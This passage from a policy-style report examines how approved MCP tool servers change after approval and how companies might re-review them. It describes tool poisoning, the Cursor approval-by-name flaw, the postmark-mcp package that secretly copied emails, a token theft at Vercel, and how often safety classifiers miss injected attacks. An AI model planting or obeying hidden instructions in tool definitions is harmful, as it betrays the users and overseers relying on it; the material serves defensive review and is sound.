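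Kraishan left out servers that had published only one version, which made up 59% of the registry. With those servers included, 21% of all servers had changed and 1.7% had moved to a new host. Bharti counted every listed server but followed each for weeks instead of months. Liu and colleagues counted tools, and classified a tool as modified even if only one sentence had been reworded.

The registry also contains many servers that nobody can be using. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 locally installed servers at random and tried once to start each one. Only 48.8% started and responded correctly, 13.3% needed credentials, and most of the others failed. An abandoned server's entry is unlikely to change, so these servers probably lower Bharti's average. Servers that a company has connected presumably work, and their entries may change more often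 than the average.

Even the study of tools compared published code, so it could miss changes to hosted servers, which vendors can make without publishing anything. According to Afsar, half of the registry's servers were available only in hosted form by August 2026. In the one small test that called live tools repeatedly, Chen and colleagues found that the answers from 7 of 59 tools changed.

No single figure gives the rate at which approved connections change. If Bharti's average applied to a company with 20 connected servers, two or three of the servers' registry entries would change each month. The tools on those servers might change more or less often, and the company would have to check the servers directly to find out.

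### Searching the registry for signs of harm

Most of these changes were probably harmless. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. About 11% appeared to have a serious one, but Kraishan lowered the estimate to roughly 7.6% after checking a sample by hand. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication, a careless setting that could have been there since the first version.

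One of the eight was tool poisoning, in which somebody hides instructions in a tool definition to manipulate the model that reads it. Kraishan found no cases. This is good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in the official registry, but the search had gaps. It looked for known wording patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It also examined the code on GitHub at only one point in time, and that code may differ from the package people install or the program a vendor runs.

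The search is weaker evidence about rug pulls, which are hostile changes made after approval. A rug pull doesn't require hidden instructions, because the person who controls the program can change what it does. For example, none of the eight categories covers an email tool that sends copies of messages to its developer.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious weakness. This correlation does not show that the changes introduced the weaknesses. Kraishan attributes it to careless developers, who produce both unstable entries and insecure code. Large projects might also publish more versions and give the scanner more code to flag, and the comparison did not adjust for project size. Frequent changes may still be a reason to look more closely at a server before connecting it.

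Documented incidents can show what a harmful change looks like and whether a rule for reopening approval would have caught it. They are not enough to work out the missing rate, since nobody knows how many hostile changes have gone unnoticed.

### Cursor's approval by name

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe a flaw they found in Cursor for the security company Check Point. Programmers who share a project in Cursor can include a settings file that lists MCP servers, with a name and a start command for each. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but afterwards recognised it only by its name. Anyone able to edit the shared project could therefore change the command, and Cursor would run the new one on a colleague's computer without asking again.

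The researchers demonstrated the flaw themselves and reported no victims. They told Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and a new version fixed the flaw on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any edit to an entry, even an added space, required new approval.

Cursor thus adopted the strict rule for this file. The old design failed because it didn't compare the whole entry, and a company that lists approved servers by name alone has much the same weakness. The new design compares the whole entry but still doesn't examine the program that the command starts. If the command fetches the latest version of a package, the package can change while the entry stays the same.

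### The postmark-mcp package

A malicious package did this in September 2025. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had put the code for its official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. A developer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

The package worked as expected for 15 versions, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded the package as malicious on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove the copies people had already installed.

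Users had approved the tool to send email, and it kept doing so. Koi says nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so the tool's definition presumably stayed the same. A fingerprint of the definition would then have matched, and repeated test calls might have returned the same answers as before.

The size of the loss is unknown. In their accounts of the attack, neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim or counted the stolen messages. Koi, which sells a product for blocking such packages, estimated that 300 organisations were using the package and that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 weekly downloads, a guess that a fifth were in active use, and another guess about how many emails each organisation sent.

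The Postmark-MCP package had probably been public for days rather than months, although Koi presents it as a trusted tool that turned malicious after long use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. The package's fifteen versions were therefore probably released over a short period and don't show a long record.

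Pinning the package version would have kept 1.0.16 out until somebody approved it. A reviewer who compared its code with the previous version would have seen a single new line that added a recipient, but going by the version number alone, it looked like a minor update.

Postmark's genuine server changed far more, growing from 4 tools to 24 in about a year, according to Postmark. The new tools can edit email templates and create webhooks, which automatically send information to a web address after events such as a delivery. Postmark also added safeguards, including labels on tools that can delete or change things and an optional list of permitted webhook addresses. A company that compared tool definitions would probably have let the malicious update through. It would have found many reasons to stop Postmark's genuine update, with some justification, because that update widened what an assistant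 could do.

Labels like Postmark's could help a reviewer sort updates, but 58.8% of the tools on working servers in Afsar's sample had no such label.

### The Vercel breach

In the 2026 attack on Vercel, a company that hosts websites, the connected AI application did not change. Its maker, Context.ai, offered an office product whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings appear to have let the employee give this access to the company's Google Workspace, which holds its email and documents.

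An attacker broke into Context.ai's systems in March and probably stole users' access tokens. One of those tokens appears to have given the attacker access to Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over an employee's account, used it to enter Vercel's systems, and read customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store passwords and keys. Vercel said this affected a limited subset of customers and only variables not marked as sensitive. It told those customers to replace their credentials, later found a few more compromised accounts, and closed the incident in October.

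The loss was real, though neither company put a value on it. It had more to do with credentials than with AI. The attacker used the token directly, and there is no sign in either account that a language model was tricked. An ordinary office application with the same permissions would have carried the same risk.

The important change to Vercel's connections came when the employee approved the application. Neither account suggests that anyone at Vercel reviewed it. The theft then gave someone else the token without changing its scope, so comparing permissions before and after the theft would have shown no difference. Context.ai detected the intrusion in March but said it learned only in April, with Vercel's help, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. Even a system that withdrew permissions as soon as a supplier reported a breach might have acted too late.

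### Which rules would have helped

A company following any one of the four views would have dealt with some of these cases, if it could also have detected the change.

| Incident | Any change reopens approval | Only significant changes | Declared purpose and limits | Continuous recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor flaw | Yes, if the software compares the whole entry | Yes, if somebody examines the new command | Only if the limits specify which commands may run | Yes, if permission depends on the command |
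| postmark-mcp | Yes, with a pinned package version | Unlikely, since it looked like a minor update | Only if the mail service enforces a limit on recipients | Only if permission depends on the package version |
| Vercel breach | Yes, when the employee connected the application | Yes, because it gave an outside service broad access | Yes, if the settings block such access | Yes, if a low ceiling blocks the connection; uncertain after the theft |

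The strict rule does best on these incidents, but the test favours it because incidents leave out the harmless changes that the rule would also have sent to a reviewer.

A careful first review could also have prevented two of the three cases. A reviewer who asked Postmark about the npm package would have learned that it wasn't genuine, and a reviewer at Vercel could have refused an application that requested access to everything. The Cursor case is the only one in which a careful first reviewer would have had nothing to find, because the entry could be harmless on the day of approval. It is also the only one with no reported victims.

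## Whether reviewers can keep up with the changes

If reviewers receive more changes than they have time to examine, they may start approving them without reading them. The company would then have more approvals on file but no more scrutiny.

### A workload estimate for 40 servers

Suppose a company has connected 40 MCP servers and reviews each one whenever its registry entry changes. In Bharti's three-month study, 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. At that rate, reviewers would have about five servers to examine each month.

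The estimate depends on what the company counts as a change.

| What the company reviews | Rate in Bharti's data | Expected reviews per month |
|---|---|---|
| Servers whose description changed | 3.3% in 30 days | 1.3 |
| Servers whose entry changed in any way | 11.9% in 30 days | 4.8 |
| Every change to an entry, one at a time | 1.47% of entries per day | 17.6 |

The last figure is much higher because it includes repeated changes to the same server. Bharti's first estimate of the work needed to recheck descriptions across the whole registry left these out and was about half the true figure. Part of the gap came from servers that joined the registry during the month, but new servers wouldn't affect a company with a fixed list.

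If changes are as concentrated among the company's servers as in the registry, two of the 40 servers would account for about 11 of the 18 monthly changes. The company could pin those two and review their updates together once a month. But the reviewer would then read several updates at once and could more easily miss a single harmful line like the one in postmark-mcp.

Reviewers' actual workload could be higher than the estimate because registry entries don't include tool definitions. Liu and colleagues found that developers had changed or withdrawn more than half of the tools in their servers' first versions, but didn't measure this over a fixed period. The estimate also leaves out the company's own changes, such as new keys and shared drives. If five assistants use the same ticket server, rewording one tool description affects five approvals, each with a different set of other connections.

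It could also be lower. Established servers change less often than new ones, and many changes to entries are routine version updates that need only a glance.

Neither Bharti nor Liu and colleagues measured how long a review takes. If each of the five monthly reviews took half a day, one person could finish them in two and a half days. If each reopened a full assessment that took ten working days, the company would need more than two full-time reviewers.

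### How practitioners respond to permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners decide whether to let an AI agent run a command, change a file or use some other resource. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether a larger group recognised the same patterns. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and the other eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

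Among respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

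About 77% of people still checked more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. That is sensible for a single request, but it could mislead someone reviewing the support assistant's read-only access to the shared drive once the assistant also has email.

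Time pressure could lead reviewers to skip the reading. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described testing whether the result worked and shipping it without reading it. Such a test would show that an email tool sends email, but probably not that it also sends a copy to a stranger.

These findings are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and online forums. Respondents may have overstated their care. For example, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read requests carefully.

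The requests were also for single actions during a task, whereas a security team reviewing five servers a month makes far fewer decisions. The findings apply most directly to designs that ask an ordinary user to approve a changed tool during a task, as ETDI's sample code does.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

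An approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of all requests, but so will a user who refuses 3% at random. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to include requests known to be dangerous.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

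Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the comparison while preparing to make the classifier the default in its own product. Even so, the testers missed so many clearly dangerous commands that a company should not count a prompt as a review without testing whether its staff catch harmful changes.

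When Claude Code instead presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected 39% of plans. Many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read more closely when requests are less frequent and explain more of what will happen. A company could therefore ask a reviewer about the email tool and everything it would connect to, instead of asking users to approve each email.

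### What change boards achieve in ordinary software

Companies have long required a manager or change board to approve software updates. DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, examined this practice in its 2019 survey of almost 1,000 technology professionals. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists the survey's statements, such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation."

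DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a fault, and what share of changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA also tested whether formal approval went with a lower failure rate and found no evidence that it did. Its explanation is that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

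The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval processes than it appears. Two of the four measures concern speed, so an approval process that delays releases can push an organisation towards the lowest group even if its software is no less reliable. The survey also recorded each organisation only once. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so in some cases the failures may have come before the approvals.

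The finding on failure rates is more relevant to AI agents, but it may not apply to rare, severe security failures. DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded the service and needed a repair. By that definition, the malicious version of postmark-mcp would have counted as a success until somebody discovered it, because the emails still arrived.

The survey was also too coarse to detect rare events. Respondents chose their failure rate from broad bands, the lowest being 0–15%. Suppose one change in 10,000 leaks confidential data, and outside approval would halve that risk. A team making 1,000 changes a year would expect one leak every ten years without approval and one every twenty years with it, and would choose the same band either way. Leaks matter even when they are rare because a company can't undo them, whereas it can usually reverse a faulty release within hours.

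*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses company records as well as questionnaires. It covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm. Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

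These figures have the same weakness as Anthropic's 97%. Teams may have fixed or withdrawn poor proposals before the board met, and major changes might have caused even more incidents without a board. The FCA's other results only partly support DORA. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, as DORA would predict, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for longer.

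DORA's later guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still recommends review by colleagues and automated tests over outside approval. But it also tells organisations to identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. It warns that if every change goes through the same process, people can't give enough attention to the ones that need it. This is a good argument against applying the strict rule with equal effort to a corrected typo and a new key.

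### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest way to help reviewers keep up is to connect fewer tools and data sources. Halving the number of servers roughly halves the number of vendor changes to review. If it also halves the sources and destinations, it cuts the paths between them to a quarter. The company loses whatever the removed tools did, and employees who miss them may connect their own, as the Vercel employee did. Replacing ten narrow tools with one web browser would leave fewer tools to review but probably give the system access to more.

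A company can also approve classes of change in advance, such as spelling corrections or replacement keys with identical permissions. Nobody then reviews each change, so a class that is too broad can allow changes the reviewers never considered. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that automatically allow certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node.js program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing any command.

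Writing good rules in advance is difficult even for people trying to be careful. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

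Automatic comparison saves work without requiring anyone to predict which changes will matter. Kraishan suggests that registries publish machine-readable differences between versions, so that applications can alert people to a change. Checking all 40 servers once a week would take about six checks a day, which a program can easily handle. The program must also use current information. Bharti's scanner, which had based some of its verdicts on outdated copies of the registry, now rejects any copy more than 24 hours old. Automatic comparison would not warn the company about changes that leave the record the same, such as a rewritten program behind an unchanged definition.

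In peer review, a colleague of the person making the change checks it instead of a board. This is quicker, and the colleague usually understands the tool. But a colleague on the support team may want the email tool as much as the person who proposed it, and may not know that the IT department has connected a shared drive. The FCA also found that peer review is prone to human error.

Peer reviewers may have less time to check changes than they used to. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes an analysis of 1,110 comments that Google software engineers made about AI tools in 2025. Engineers said the tools helped them write code faster but left reviewers with more to check. DORA's survey that year found that organisations using more AI released more software, but their releases were less stable.

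AI-assisted review can handle far more changes than people can, and Anthropic's classifier was much better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands. But when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against three Claude models protected by the classifier. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test is a poor measure of how much protection the classifier added.

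None of these tests had an AI reviewer judge a changed tool definition or a new combination of connections. A hostile vendor could write a definition to mislead both the reviewing model and the agent, and wording that misled one company's reviewer would probably mislead the reviewer at every other company using the same model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An AI reviewer could help them most by picking out the few changes worth an hour of their time.

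### Who reviews a vendor's change

When the vendor rewords the ticket tool's description in change A, it knows what it altered and why, and it could explain this to all its customers in one paragraph. If 500 customers instead each spent half an hour working out what the new wording meant, they would spend 250 hours in total.

A tool vendor doesn't know what else each customer has connected to its AI system. A new option to attach files to tickets might be harmless at one company and expose private documents at another. So the vendor should describe and test the change to its tool, and each customer should decide whether it is acceptable in their own system.

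Customers often don't get the information they need to review suppliers' changes. Most firms in the FCA's review didn't track changes made by outside suppliers, and firms said that suppliers often didn't announce them. Yet changes caused 22% of the supplier incidents that financial firms reported to the FCA in 2019. People at the FCA's workshops suggested using contracts to make suppliers communicate better.

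A contract for a tool server could require the vendor to give notice before a change, supply the old and new definitions, and keep the old version running until the customer has decided whether to accept the change. Vendors would have to maintain several versions at once, and the contract would need an exception for urgent security fixes. A customer can't demand any of this from a volunteer who publishes a free server. The customer has to do the work itself, pay someone else to do it, or use another tool.

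Notices also depend on the vendor's honesty and judgement. The developer of postmark-mcp was unlikely to announce the extra recipient. Even an honest vendor has a reason to describe its changes as minor, and so do cloud providers now that FedRAMP lets them classify most changes themselves and notify agencies instead of asking permission. Customers therefore need their own way to detect changes, such as pinning, even if they rely on the vendor to explain them.

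A platform that connects vendors and customers can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI already reviews updates to publicly listed plugins before they reach ChatGPT users, so customers don't each have to check the same text. Its reviewers can't consider every customer's other connections, but the platform's software could warn an administrator when an update would give an assistant its first way to send data from private files to outside recipients.

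Someone at the customer still has to respond to that warning. A reviewer who has no stake in the task and has the authority to leave the tool blocked is more likely to read what has changed than the employee whose tool has just stopped working. That employee is a poor choice, especially with three hours left to finish a job.
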